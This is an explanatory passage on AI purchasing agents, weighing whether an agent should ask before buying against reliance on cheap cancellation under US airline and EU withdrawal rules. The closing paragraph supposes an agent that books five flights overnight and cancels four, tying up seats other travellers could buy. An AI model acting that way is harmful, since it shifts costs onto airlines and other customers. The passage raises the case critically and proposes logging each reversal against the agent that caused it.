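If the user can cancel a purchase cheaply, the agent has less need to ask first. For reservations made at least a week before departure, US federal regulations (eCFR) require airlines to either hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or allow cancellation within 24 hours without penalty. According to SmarterTravel, the airline can choose which option to offer, and the rule doesn't cover bookings through online travel agencies.

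Suppose the agent books the $540 flight directly with an airline that allows cancellation, at 23:40 on Tuesday. The ticket is refundable until 23:40 on Wednesday, even if the airline sells it as non-refundable. If *u* is the chance that the traveller notices the problem and cancels in time, the expected loss is (1 − u) × (1 − p) × L. This is $5.40 if u is 0.8, so the agent should still ask, but only $1.35 if u is 0.95.

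The traveller may ignore the confirmation message as easily as a prompt, but has a day to read it and doesn't have to be awake when the agent finds the fare. The message should mention the connection and the deadline.

EU consumers have 14 days to withdraw from many online purchases. Since 19 June 2026, online traders have had to provide an easy-to-find withdrawal function (De Smedt, *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*). According to a summary on Mondaq, this requirement does not cover perishable goods or certain hotel bookings, so it wouldn't help with 500 fresh apples. The right to withdraw also excludes passenger transport, so it wouldn't help with the flight either.

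| Purchase | A question before paying | A period for cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable flight | Helps if it explains the connection | Helps if the traveller notices in time |
| Wrong quantity | Helps if the buyer sees "500" | Little help with fresh food, unless the grocer accepts a cancellation |
| Misled agent | Little help if the user believes the same false description | Little help if the shop has no intention of giving refunds |
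| Change of mind | No help, because the buyer still wants the goods | Helps, with no need to claim that the purchase was unauthorised |

Easy cancellation could also make agents more careless. Bhatia and Neuman suspect that developers would let agents guess more often if somebody else bore the cost of reversing the agents' mistakes, though nobody has measured this effect in agents. Bhatia and Neuman suggest recording every reversal against the agent that caused it, even when the user gets all the money back. Without this record, an agent could book five flights at night and cancel four in the morning at no cost to its user, while the airline held seats it could have sold to other people.
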